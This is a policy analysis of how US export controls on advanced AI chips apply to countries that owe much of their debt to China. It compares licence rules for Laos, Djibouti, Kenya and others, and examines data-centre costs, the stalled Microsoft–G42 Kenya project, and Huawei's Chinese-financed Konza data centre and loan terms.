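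| Country | Share of public external debt owed to Chinese lenders | Group that triggers a licence | Advanced chips for an ordinary local buyer | Tier under the AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | About half | D:1 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |
| Djibouti | About half | None | No licence | Middle |
| Angola | About a third | None | No licence | Middle |
| Zambia | About a third | None | No licence | Middle |
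| Cambodia | About a third | D:1 | Licence, not presumed denied | Bottom |
| Kyrgyzstan | About a third | D:1 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |
| Tajikistan | 10–30% | D:1 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |
| Mongolia | 10–30% | D:1 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |
| Pakistan | 10–30% | D:4 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |
| DR Congo | 10–30% | D:5 | Licence, presumed denied | Bottom |
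| Zimbabwe | 10–30% | D:5 | Licence, presumed denied | Bottom |
| Ethiopia | 10–30% | None in the BIS table | No licence, if the BIS table is right | Middle |
| Kenya | 10–30% | None | No licence | Middle |
| Sri Lanka | 10–30% | None | No licence | Middle |
| Egypt | About 5% | D:4 | Licence, not presumed denied | Middle |

In its January 2026 rule, BIS applied the presumption of denial to D:5 countries, Macau, and companies with parents in either. That policy does not cover a Laotian or Pakistani buyer, so BIS should judge the buyer's order on its facts, but it can still refuse.

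The same rule leaves Congo and Zimbabwe under a stricter policy than China for some older chips. It lets BIS consider exports of these chips case by case, but only for users in China and Macau. An American exporter who meets the conditions can get a case-by-case review for H200s going to Shanghai, while the same chips would face a presumption of denial if they were going to Kinshasa or Harare. US officials do not seem to consider Congolese companies more dangerous than Chinese ones. BIS wrote the exception for a particular trade with China and left its policy for every other embargoed country unchanged.

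Ethiopia's status under the rules is uncertain. BIS takes the D:5 column from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and a note to the table gives the State Department's list priority where the two differ. The State Department restricted arms exports to Ethiopia's security forces in November 2021, during the war in Tigray. BIS did not list Ethiopia in D:5, but if that restriction still stands and counts as an embargo, Ethiopian buyers face a presumption of denial.

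Group B in the BIS table gives countries easier terms for certain goods that BIS controls for national-security reasons, but it is not a list of safe destinations. Pakistan, Egypt, Congo and Zimbabwe are in Group B and still need a licence for advanced AI chips because they are also in a D group.

### Why the groups do not follow the debt

The current country groups date from 1996, but D:1 reflects the Cold War. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan were Soviet republics, Mongolia was a Soviet ally, and Laos and Cambodia had communist governments. All five are still in D:1. D:4 covers Pakistan and much of the Middle East because of missile programmes. Congo and Zimbabwe are in D:5 because they are under US arms embargoes, imposed because of civil war in Congo and political repression in Zimbabwe.

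Most African countries were on none of the three lists. They were not in the Soviet bloc's trade system, few had missile programmes, and Washington embargoed only some of those with civil wars. The groups already existed when China lent heavily to many of these countries after 2000. BIS had no reason to move a country into D:1 for taking a Chinese railway loan, and it used its existing lists when it extended the AI chip requirement in October 2023.

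Countries move between lists, usually because their relations with Washington have changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) listed both Ukraine and Tajikistan in D:1, but only Tajikistan remains there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1, D:2, D:3 and D:4 while the US government was trying to force President Nicolás Maduro from office. Venezuela had already been one of China's largest debtors for years while it was in Group B.

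Even a Chinese military presence doesn't reliably put a country in a D group. China opened its first overseas military base in Djibouti in 2017, a few miles from a large American one, and Djibouti isn't in any D group. Cambodia entered D:5 when the United States imposed an arms embargo on it in December 2021 over Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights, after China had begun work at Cambodia's Ream naval base. This suggests that Washington can use the groups against Chinese influence, but it was responding to the naval base, not to Cambodia's loans.

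Whether the mismatch is a fault depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep computing power out of China, the old lists happen to work fairly well. All of China's fourteen land neighbours except Bhutan, India and Nepal are in a D group that triggers the licence. Laos, Pakistan, Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan all border China, whereas none of the six unlisted countries in the table does. However, smugglers can move a few crates of chips without a land border, and BIS added Singapore and Malaysia in November because of diversion rather than debt.

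The lists fit the other two aims less well. American sellers can compete with Chinese ones more easily in Angola, where they need no licence, than in Laos, where they do. But the licence requirement gives Washington leverage to win concessions from Laos that it lacks with Angola. If it wants Angola to drop a Chinese supplier, it has no routine approval to withhold from an Angolan state company. It could threaten to add Angola to the list of countries that need a licence, but that would be more public and hostile than delaying an application.

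### Cambodia after the embargo

Whether a country is in D:5 matters to its chip buyers, and Cambodia recently left the group. The White House announced the end of the arms embargo on Cambodia on 26 October 2025, the day it signed a trade agreement with the country. The State Department cited renewed defence cooperation and Cambodia's efforts against transnational crime, according to Khaosod English's *US removes Cambodia from arms-embargo country list* (2026). BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 on 3 February 2026 to reflect the end of the embargo.

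Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* calls the move a clear loosening, which is correct for AI chips. A Cambodian company still needs a licence, because the country remains in D:1, but it no longer faces a presumption of denial. Restrictions on sales to military users also remain, so a data centre for Cambodia's armed forces would be much harder to license than one for its tax office.

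The change also affects Cambodian companies outside Cambodia. The headquarters test covers companies from every D:5 country, so until February a Cambodian bank's subsidiary in Kenya would have needed a licence for advanced chips. It no longer needs one, but a Zimbabwean bank's subsidiary in Kenya still does, and its application would face a presumption of denial.

Since November, Congolese and Zimbabwean customers have also counted towards the remote-access threshold of 758 H100s, because both countries are in D:5. A bank in Harare is unlikely to rent that many soon, but BIS could have covered Chinese customers without also covering companies from these two poor African countries. In January it required exporters selling chips to China to name any remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and it could have used the same list in November.

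### Two orders for 1,000 chips

Laos and Djibouti owe China similar shares of their debt but are in different country groups. If a data-centre operator in each country ordered 1,000 H100s, each order would cost $50 million installed and need one megawatt, at the prices and power allowance used earlier.

If each operator is owned by its own government, the Laotian order needs a licence because Laos is in Country Group D:1, but the Djiboutian order does not, provided the exporter knows of no prohibited user or use. Borrowing from China Eximbank or hiring a Chinese building contractor would not change either result.

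Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the operator's customers. If the Djiboutian operator rents 700 of its chips to a Chinese company, the sale needs no licence because the operator stays below the remote-access threshold. Renting all 1,000 to that company would mean the sale needs a licence, and BIS will consider the application case by case. The local subsidiary of a Chinese railway or mining company also counts as a Chinese customer. Where such companies are among the largest employers, a national data centre could serve several of them without seeking business abroad.

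In Laos, BIS can control rentals to Chinese companies even below the threshold, because the operator needs a licence for the chips and BIS could make it a condition that no Chinese company uses any of them. An operator in Djibouti may not need a licence, in which case BIS could not impose that condition through one.

If a Chinese company owns each operator, the outcome is the same in both countries. Under the headquarters test, both orders need a licence and face a presumption of denial.

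| Order for 1,000 H100s | Laos (D:1) | Djibouti (no D group) |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned operator, no Chinese customers | Licence, not presumed denied | No licence |
| State-owned operator, 700 chips rented to a Chinese company | Licence, not presumed denied | No licence |
| State-owned operator, all 1,000 rented to a Chinese company | Licence for the destination, and for the remote access, which BIS judges case by case | Licence for the remote access, which BIS judges case by case |
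| Chinese-owned operator | Licence, presumed denied | Licence, presumed denied |

In the Djibouti column, a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H100s will probably be refused permission if it tries to own them and has a chance if it rents them, but it needs no permission if it uses only 700. There is a case for treating renting more leniently, because an owner can do what it likes with the chips, while a company that rents them out can cut off a customer. In this example, though, the company renting them out is owned by a state that owes half its external debt to China, and it may be reluctant to cut off a large Chinese customer.

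When BIS eased its policy for China in January, it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. As a result, a Chinese company that cannot buy H100s for use in Djibouti might still be able to buy H200s for use in Shanghai.

Ownership is sometimes less clear than in these examples. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, and in a heavily indebted country those owners can change. Laos built its railway to the Chinese border through a joint venture that is 70% Chinese. As its debts grew, it gave a Chinese state company, China Southern Power Grid, majority control of its high-voltage transmission company. If either business built a data centre, BIS would probably treat it as Chinese-owned, even if its name, staff and customers were all Laotian. In Djibouti, the state-owned China Merchants group has held only 23.5% of the port company,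 which is probably too little to meet the test.

Debt can therefore affect the licence indirectly. Borrowing from China doesn't change a government's treatment under the rules, but if the government repays by handing over a company, that company may no longer be able to buy American chips. Under the May 2026 guidance, the company could probably keep using the chips it already has, but it would need a licence to replace them.

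### The same orders under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated the two countries alike. Its bottom tier consisted of D:5 countries and Macau. Only three of the fifteen borrowers would have been in it, namely Congo, Zimbabwe and Cambodia, which was then still under embargo. The other twelve were in the middle tier. Angola, Kenya and Laos would each have had a quota of about 50,000 H100s, although Laos has a far smaller economy.

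Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned as too burdensome, a state-owned operator in either Laos or Djibouti could have bought its 1,000 H100s through the exemption for small buyers. For an order of this size, that rule would have been less restrictive for Laos than the current one. Djibouti is better off now, because its operator needs neither a licence nor an exemption. The Chinese-owned operators would have gained nothing, because the AI Diffusion Rule kept the headquarters test.

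The present rules are looser than the quota would have been on very large orders from unlisted countries. A Djiboutian company with no Chinese parent or customers could in principle order 100,000 H100s without a licence, twice what the quota would have allowed the whole country. At $50,000 each, they would cost $5 billion, more than Djibouti produces in a year.

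## Money and electricity as limits on AI hardware

US export licences do not appear to be the main obstacle to getting AI chips into countries that borrow from China. Kenyan companies can buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, but a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 announced there in May 2024 was still stalled more than two years later. Egyptian companies do need a licence, yet three firms signed a $1 billion agreement in September 2026 for an AI data centre in Egypt. Two projects prove little, but a worldwide count of AI sites by University of Oxford researchers suggests the same.

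### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examined the websites and customer interfaces of the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. It listed every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that a customer selects by location, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. It found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

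The United States, China and 15 other places had chips suitable for training large models. The researchers counted Hong Kong separately from China. Another 13 countries had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is slow for training but adequate for running models. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100. The researchers call the rest of the world the "Compute Desert" and say it contains all the lower-middle-income and low-income countries, but their table shows at least one exception, India, which had three regions with AI chips.

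*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the exercise with nine companies that together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips for training, and nine could only run models. South Africa was the only African country on the list. Deloitte attributes a total of 34 countries to the Oxford researchers, also with 24 for training, but 33 is the better figure because it equals the sum of 24 and nine. The extra country may be Hong Kong.

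The rise from 30 countries to 33 does not reliably measure growth, because the researchers added three European companies between the counts. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100s in 2023, but Brazil was the only South American country in the later count. Either the cloud companies had withdrawn their old chips or the researchers had stopped counting them.

Hawkins and her co-authors also asked who owned the data centres and who designed the chips. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions run by their own companies. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the findings, puts the American share of the chips at over 95%. A country that attracts a cloud region therefore usually gets American chips in a foreign company's data centre.

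*The geography of AI compute*, an OECD article on the method, acknowledges that a census of this kind shows which chips a region offers but not how many. A region with eight chips therefore counts the same as one with 8,000. The census also leaves out government supercomputers, companies' private clusters and small local providers, so it could easily miss a poor country's only AI servers. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports capacity instead, giving Africa 0.6% of the world's total for data centres, but that figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips and doesn't separate one country from another.

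### Borrowers with and without a licence requirement

None of the fifteen borrowers compared earlier appears in the 2023 census. The six cloud companies had no region of any kind in Laos, Pakistan or Egypt, which now need a licence for US chips, or in Kenya, Angola or Djibouti, which don't. Nine of the fifteen need a licence, if Ethiopia is counted among the six that don't. Eight of the fifteen are in Africa, and the later study found no AI chips in any of those eight.

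No cloud company offered V100s in Vientiane or Lusaka, although none would have needed a licence from BIS to do so. BIS's licence requirement for countries such as Laos and Pakistan took effect in November 2023, a month after the researchers collected their data, and the V100 was too slow to need a licence even then.

Norway, Spain, Finland, Poland and Belgium are rich countries, but their cloud regions in the census had none of the five AI chips either. These countries could pay and needed no licence, so the reason must be that cloud companies prefer to concentrate expensive chips in a few places. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that there was "no point spreading the capacity everywhere".

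This suggests that the licence requirement is not the main cause, but doesn't prove it. When both groups have nothing, the comparison can't show how a licence requirement would affect a country that was ready to buy. A country can also face two obstacles at once. Pakistan may lack the customers for a large AI site and also find it hard to get a licence, in which case removing only one obstacle would change nothing. Fifteen countries are also a small sample, and they differ in size, income and politics as well as in how BIS treats them.

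### The cost of 1,000 chips in Kenya

Suppose Kenya's government wants 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which came out in 2025. Each server holds eight, so it needs 125 servers. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers draw 1.75 megawatts, and adding 40% for cooling and losses brings that to 2.45 megawatts. Kenya paid roughly 8% to 9.5% on the dollar bonds it issued in 2025, so this example uses an interest rate of 9%. The prices are round assumptions, and the total cost leaves out staff, taxes and repairs.

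| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 125 at $500,000 | $62.5 million |
| Network, storage and spares | 20% of the cost of the servers | $12.5 million |
| Building, cooling and generators | $12 million per megawatt of servers | $21 million |
| **Total to build** | | **$96 million** |
| Replacing the equipment | Every five years | $15 million a year |
| Replacing the building | Every 20 years | $1.1 million a year |
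| Interest | 9% of $96 million | $8.6 million a year |
| Electricity | 21.5 million kilowatt-hours at 16 cents | $3.4 million a year |
| **Total to own and run** | | **$28.1 million a year** |

Kenya budgets roughly $100 million a year for its digital programmes, so the $96 million cluster would take nearly all of one year's budget. But that is less than 1% of the more than $10 billion the government spends each year servicing its domestic and foreign debt. Kenya could afford the cluster if its president made it a high enough priority, though the technology ministry could not buy it from its own budget. For Djibouti, the same cluster would cost about 2% of annual GDP.

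Electricity is the smallest of the large running costs. Interest costs two and a half times as much, and depreciation of the equipment costs more than either. Borrowing at 2% instead of 9% would save Kenya $6.7 million a year, nearly twice the electricity bill. Cheap credit would therefore reduce the cost of a project like this more than cheap geothermal power would.

### Power supply and outages

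A 2.45-megawatt cluster would hardly affect Kenya's national grid. National demand peaked at 2,444 megawatts in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft–G42 Kenya AI Data Center Stalls Over Power Guarantees and Grid Limits*, and the cluster would draw about 0.1% of that.

Outages add only modestly to the cost. If diesel power costs 35 cents a kilowatt-hour and the grid fails for a tenth of the year, the generators add $0.4 million to the annual bill. In 2024, when drought emptied the reservoir behind Zambia's largest dam, many Zambians had electricity for only a few hours a day. Running the cluster on diesel for 17 hours a day all year would add $2.9 million, or about 10% of the yearly cost, which is a significant expense but would not make an otherwise sound project unviable.

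Diesel generators are impractical for a large data centre. Generators for 2.45 megawatts burn roughly 660 litres of diesel an hour, while those for 100 megawatts burn 27,000 litres, or most of a road tanker. A site that large needs a dependable grid or its own power station, so a poor electricity supply limits the size of a country's data centres long before it prevents the country from having any.

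Some developers plan to avoid the grid. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the Amaco Energy Group's plan to run an AI site with no connection to Kenya's national supply. Awonusi (2026) warns in *The grid inside the grid* that electricity deals for AI sites may create "private power islands" inside public systems. Households could then live beside a reliable power supply that they cannot use. But a data centre that shared the grid would compete with households for electricity, so a government with little to spare may prefer an off-grid site.

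### Why the Microsoft–G42 project stalled

There are two accounts of what went wrong with Microsoft's $1 billion data centre in Kenya. President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) quotes him as saying that Kenya would have to cut off half the country to switch on the data centre, which would need a third of the national capacity of about 3,000 megawatts.

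The full site would need 1,000 megawatts, but Particle.news gives the first phase as about 100. At the prices in the example, $1 billion pays for only 25 megawatts of AI servers and buildings, and 1,000 megawatts would cost around $39 billion. Ordinary cloud servers cost less per megawatt, so Microsoft could have built more capacity with the money, but not 1,000 megawatts. Ruto was describing the full site, which nobody had offered to fund, and was also trying to win support for a $38 billion programme of power stations and other public works. Even 100 megawatts would have been a strain for Kenya, though it is about 4% of the country's peak demand, not half.

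The other account is that the project lacked paying customers, and it seems better supported than the president's. Microsoft wanted Kenya's government to promise to buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, but the government would not commit to as much as the company asked, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Private customers in the region could not fill a $1 billion site. Semafor reports that Kenya's treasury also declined to approve the technology ministry's plan for the project.

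Neither account mentions a US licence. G42's nationality would not have triggered a licence requirement under the headquarters test. The Kenyan government says the project has not been cancelled, and the companies may build something smaller. In September, Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

Smaller Kenyan projects have done better. Airtel Africa started building a 44-megawatt data centre outside Nairobi in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. Oracle is preparing to open a Nairobi cloud region in a building owned by a local company, iXAfrica. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that officials met Oracle about it on 13 November. Experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) recommend building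 on this scale. A company that rents space in an existing building can begin with a few servers and add more as customers arrive, without asking the government to guarantee its income.

### Cassava's sites in South Africa and Egypt

The best evidence of African demand comes from Cassava Technologies, which runs fibre networks and data centres across the continent. In March 2026 it announced an AI site with Nvidia chips in South Africa. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by November Cassava had filled its Cape Town site and was trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for more Nvidia chips. The possible investors are from the Middle East and the United States, and the talks may not lead to a deal.

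A full site shows that some African customers will pay for local AI chips, but this is limited evidence because Cassava did not say how many chips it had, and a small cluster fills quickly. South Africa also has the continent's largest economy and owes little of its debt to China. Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa while its Kenyan talks were failing.

Cassava's founder, Strive Masiyiwa, comes from Zimbabwe, a D:5 country, but a founder's nationality does not matter under the headquarters test.

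In Egypt, Cassava signed agreements with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric on 8 September 2026 for a site that will start at 20 megawatts (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Elsewedy will build the substations, Cassava will run the site and rent out the chips, and Vodafone will bring business customers. At the prices in the Kenyan example, a 20-megawatt site would need about 8,000 chips in steady use to pay for itself and would cost nearly $800 million to build, so the announced budget is plausible. Elsewedy's power supply and Vodafone's existing customers address the problems that defeated the Kenyan project.

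| Project | Does the country need a licence? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, Kenya | No | Stalled but not cancelled |
| Oracle, Nairobi | No | Preparing to open |
| Airtel Africa, near Nairobi | No | Construction began in 2025 |
| Amaco, Mombasa | No | Proposed |
| Cassava, Cape Town | No | Running and reportedly full |
| Cassava, Vodafone and Elsewedy, Egypt | Yes | Agreements signed |

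### Rented chips and late deliveries

An owner has to keep the chips busy to cover their cost. The Kenyan cluster costs $28.1 million a year, or $3.21 per chip for every hour of the year. If customers use only half those hours, the owner has to charge $6.42 per chip-hour to break even, and if they use a quarter, $12.84. A foreign cloud company can spread the cost of idle chips over customers in many countries, so it can usually charge less. A Kenyan start-up that needs eight chips for a week therefore has little reason to pay more for local ones.

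Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without much loss of performance. Location matters more for voice assistants, which annoy people if they answer late, and for tax or health records that a government will not allow abroad. Cassava Technologies is targeting customers with these needs through a service that runs Nvidia's Nemotron models on local machines, announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

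Renting also weakens the effect of licence requirements. If BIS refuses to let a Laotian company import 1,000 chips, the company can still rent chips in another country, because Laos is not in Country Group D:5. The refusal therefore affects where the chips are located much more than whether Laotians can use them.

Buyers who want their own chips may have to wait for the newest ones. One expert interviewed by the Oxford researchers assumed that almost all new chips go to North America first. Delphi Digital, an investment research firm, writes that Nvidia has served its largest cloud customers first, which often leaves small national clouds with hardware a generation old. Older hardware is a serious handicap for a company that hopes to compete with Amazon on price, but only an inconvenience for a ministry that wants to run a translation service.

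### Whether licence uncertainty deters investors

Licences may matter more than these projects suggest. An investor has to pay for land, power lines and a building before the chips arrive, and BIS may delay its decision or refuse. The rules also keep changing, as the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule showed, so a country that needs no licence today could need one later. An investor in Kenya might fear this almost as much as one in Egypt. If so, uncertainty would hold back investment in both groups of countries, and comparing them would not reveal this effect.

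In the Kenyan example, if the building is ready and BIS takes another year to decide, the owner pays about $1.9 million in interest while it sits empty. If BIS refuses, the owner has spent $21 million on a building that may suit ordinary servers, but at a lower rent. An investor who assumed a one in five chance of refusal and no value from other uses would expect to lose $4.2 million, or a little over 4% of the project's cost. That is enough to make a barely profitable project unprofitable, but it can't explain why companies offered no AI chips in fifteen countries, especially when the V100 needed no licence.

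Investors rarely announce projects they decided not to start, so a lack of complaints about licences proves little. A refused licence also harms a large project more than a small one, because the owner may have built a substation for it. Brookings researchers advise governments to reduce such risks by using several suppliers. But a second supplier helps an investor only if its chips can run the customers' software.

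The Egyptian project should provide better evidence than anything available so far. It has a budget, a builder and a company with customers, but it still needs chips that require a US licence. If its lenders refuse to fund construction until BIS approves the chips, that will be direct evidence that the licence requirement deters investment.

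## How Chinese finance affects the choice of hardware

When Microsoft's Kenyan project stalled, the government already had its own data centre. Huawei had built it at Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi, with a loan to Kenya from China Eximbank. Kenya has to repay the loan whether or not the data centre has customers, so Huawei did not need the guaranteed sales that Microsoft asked for. Kenya could use the loan only to pay for Huawei's contract, but it had signed that contract almost two years before the bank lent the money.

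### From proposal to equipment order

A Chinese-financed project often starts when a contractor proposes a design to a ministry. The two sign a commercial contract, which usually takes effect once the money is available. The finance ministry then applies for a Chinese loan to cover the contract. China Eximbank requires projects funded by its concessional loans to use a Chinese contractor and, in principle, to get at least half of their goods and services from China. The bank normally pays the contractor directly as the work proceeds, and the government repays the bank.

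At Konza in Kenya, Huawei signed the contract almost two years before China Eximbank lent the money for it. Techweez (2017) reported that Huawei agreed in May 2017 to develop a cloud service for the Kenyan government, with President Uhuru Kenyatta as witness. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan* describes the later steps. Huawei and the technology ministry proposed a data centre, a surveillance system, traffic controls and a city network, and signed the contract on 22 June 2017. On 26 April 2019 China Eximbank lent Kenya 1.225 billion yuan, about $185 million in 2023 prices, at 2% interest to pay for the project. Principal repayments began to fall due in March 2026, after seven years, and the last is due in September 2038.

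Two earlier Huawei contracts in Kenya also came before the loans that paid for them, according to AidData, and those loans covered the full cost.

| Kenya and Huawei signed the contract | Value of the contract | Year of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | $72.5 million | 2012 |
| December 2014 | $98.65 million | 2016 |
| June 2017 (Konza) | Financed by the loan of 1.225 billion yuan | 2019 |

The ministry had already chosen its supplier by the time each loan arrived. The prospect of cheap credit may still have influenced that choice from the start, because only a Chinese contractor could bring it. The dates don't show whether Kenya would have picked Huawei without the cheap credit. Huawei already knew the ministry and its networks, which would also have helped it in an open competition.

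The credit was valuable. AidData calculates that the Konza loan has a "grant element" of 55.6%, meaning Kenya's future payments are worth only 44.4% of the loan in today's money. That figure corresponds to a discount rate of about 10% a year, close to the interest rate on Kenya's own dollar bonds. Measured this way, Kenya received $185 million of work for about $82 million, and a competitor who wanted cash would have had to charge less than half Huawei's price to match the offer. At a discount rate of 5%, the grant element falls to about 28%, but few server sellers could cut their prices by even that much.

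Direct payment ensures that the money goes to the chosen supplier, but it can also make the spending hard to check. Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment* reports that Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, questioned the Chinese lender's payments of 4.4 billion shillings to Huawei for Konza because the lender could not produce documents to validate them.

A contract like this also makes it difficult to install American AI chips. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, three weeks after Kenya signed the loan. American exporters therefore need a licence to sell controlled goods to Huawei, even if Huawei is buying them for a customer in Kenya. If Huawei supplies a complete data centre, it can hardly include Nvidia accelerators, although China Eximbank's content rule might allow some foreign equipment. The Kenyan government could still buy Nvidia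 chips itself and install them in Huawei's building.

### What the data centres hold

The Konza data center mainly stores government records and runs ordinary software. *Addendum 3* (2026), from Kenya's National Treasury, says it has 144 racks, about 100 of them in use, and hosts 145 of 451 government institutions. Its storage is full, but customers use only 41% of its processing capacity. The equipment draws about 300 kilowatts out of a certified 706.

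The Treasury's list of Konza's capacity does not include AI accelerators. Its expansion plans do not explicitly include any either, and the Treasury expects somebody to provide them separately from the main project. Konza may already have a few, because analysing video from 600 surveillance cameras is a common use for them, but the Treasury's figures do not suggest a large cluster.

The building could house a small cluster. Each rack can supply roughly 7 kilowatts, while a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips draws about 14, so each server would need the power supply of two racks. The 44 empty racks could power 22 servers, or 176 chips, if the cooling system could handle that much heat in one place. That many chips could run models for several ministries. The 1,000-chip cluster costed earlier would need 1.75 megawatts for its servers, nearly all the capacity that Konza hopes to have after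 its expansion.

Konza earns far too little to repay its loan. Its revenue averaged 126.3 million shillings a year over three years, according to Konza Technopolis' *Konza Cloud Expansion and Smart City Facilities Feasibility Study Report* (2026). The loan was worth about 17 billion shillings when Kenya signed it, so 2% interest on the full amount is 340 million shillings a year. If Kenya repays the principal in equal half-yearly instalments, those repayments add 1.3 billion a year. Some of the loan paid for cameras and traffic systems that were not meant to earn money, but a private investor would probably not have built the data centre on these terms. Chinese credit seems to have given Kenya computing equipment that it would otherwise have bought later or not at all.

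Huawei built similar sites elsewhere in Africa. Zambia used Chinese credit for its national data centre in Lusaka, which opened in 2017 and cost about $75 million. Senegal used a Chinese loan for its data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, which opened in 2021 and cost about €70 million. President Macky Sall ordered ministries to move their data there from servers abroad. Both governments wanted the sites mainly for storing data and running public services, and neither presented its site as an AI cluster. Diamniadio also has a supercomputer that Senegal bought from the French company Atos, so the Chinese loan for the data centre did not prevent the government from buying elsewhere for another purpose.

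### The cost of changing supplier

Once a data centre is running, software probably ties a government to its supplier more than the servers do. Huawei Cloud reports that Konza chose Huawei Cloud Stack, software that divides a data centre's computing power and storage among many users. Ministries that move their systems to this platform may rely on its databases, security settings and backup tools. Their staff learn to use it, and Huawei's engineers know how to repair it.

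A connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer the 1,292 terabytes stored at Konza in about 12 days. Moving 145 institutions to another platform could take years, because engineers would have to adapt and test each system while officials were still using it. A new supplier would need to retrain the staff, and the government might have to pay for two platforms during the change.

A government can avoid most of these costs by leaving the old platform in place and buying its AI servers from another company. The servers can exchange data with Huawei's equipment over an ordinary network. Kenya's plan to provide AI chips separately would make this easier.

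Konza's managers are considering other suppliers. Their feasibility study sets out one option with Huawei servers and storage and another with Dell or HP equipment. The Treasury is also considering links with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, provided that sensitive data stays in Kenya. *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the city's development authority signed an agreement with Amazon in August 2026. The agreement covers cloud services, training and an "Outpost", Amazon's name for its own servers installed at a customer's premises. If Amazon installs the Outpost, American hardware will be running in a city whose data centre was a Chinese project from the start.

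Kenya also wants to finance the next phase differently. According to the National Treasury's *Terms of Reference for Transaction Advisory Services for the Konza Cloud Expansion* (2026), a private partner will pay for the expansion and operate the site, while the state keeps the core infrastructure. Companies will compete for the contract. The government hopes to raise much of the money from Kenyan pension funds, insurers and banks, partly to reduce foreign borrowing.

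A Chinese company could win the role of private partner, and the private partner would set up a project company. A project company with a Chinese parent would fail the headquarters test in the US export controls if it bought the equipment. Kenya could keep the option of American chips open by buying the equipment in the state's own name.

Chinese loans paid for only part of the city. Techweez (2024) lists $391 million for roads and other basic infrastructure under an agreement with the Italian bank UniCredit, $170 million from China Eximbank, $80 million from South Korea for a science institute and $30 million from Kenya. The Chinese money is about a quarter of this total. Each lender seems to have influenced the choice of equipment only in the part it financed.

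### Clauses that give lenders influence

Chinese loan contracts also contain terms that could, in theory, affect a government's later decisions. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021), the main study of these terms, analysed 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and public borrowers in 24 developing countries. The contracts date from 2000 to 2020 and are worth $36.6 billion. China Eximbank or China Development Bank was the lender in 84 of them.

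The researchers found the contracts in public registers and official gazettes and on parliamentary websites, so the sample over-represents countries that publish them. Cameroon accounts for 23 of the contracts. Of the fifteen borrowers compared earlier, only Kyrgyzstan and the Democratic Republic of Congo appear, with eight contracts between them. Kenya is not in the sample, but each Chinese bank tends to use its own standard forms, so the Konza contract probably resembles China Eximbank's other concessional loan contracts.

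| Clause | How common it is in the sample | Could buying American AI chips trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender can demand early repayment after certain changes in law or policy | More than 90% of contracts | Very unlikely |
| Default on another debt counts as default on this one (cross-default) | 98% of contracts, including all from the two policy banks | No |
| Harm to a Chinese company's interests counts as default | About half of China Development Bank's contracts | Possibly, if the government also banned a Chinese supplier |
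| An end to diplomatic relations with China counts as default | All of China Development Bank's contracts | No |

China Eximbank's usual clause on policy changes applies when a change makes it "impossible for either the Lender or the Borrower to perform its obligations". Buying Nvidia chips should not trigger it, because the government could still repay its loan. But four out of five of the bank's non-concessional loans have a broader clause, which lets the bank cancel a loan that it decides is contrary to a directive from "any agency". A Chinese ministry could conceivably issue such a directive, and if the bank then cancelled the loan, the borrower would owe the whole amount at once.

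Clauses that protect Chinese companies are more relevant to technology. Under a 2010 contract between China Development Bank and Ecuador, the government defaults if it takes action that would disadvantage a Chinese company doing business in Ecuador, unless the action has general effect. A government that banned Huawei by name might breach such a clause. It would have a better defence if it set a security standard for all suppliers, and an ordinary purchase from Nvidia after a fair competition would be unlikely to breach the clause. The sample includes only seven or eight China Development Bank contracts, so "about half" means three or four.

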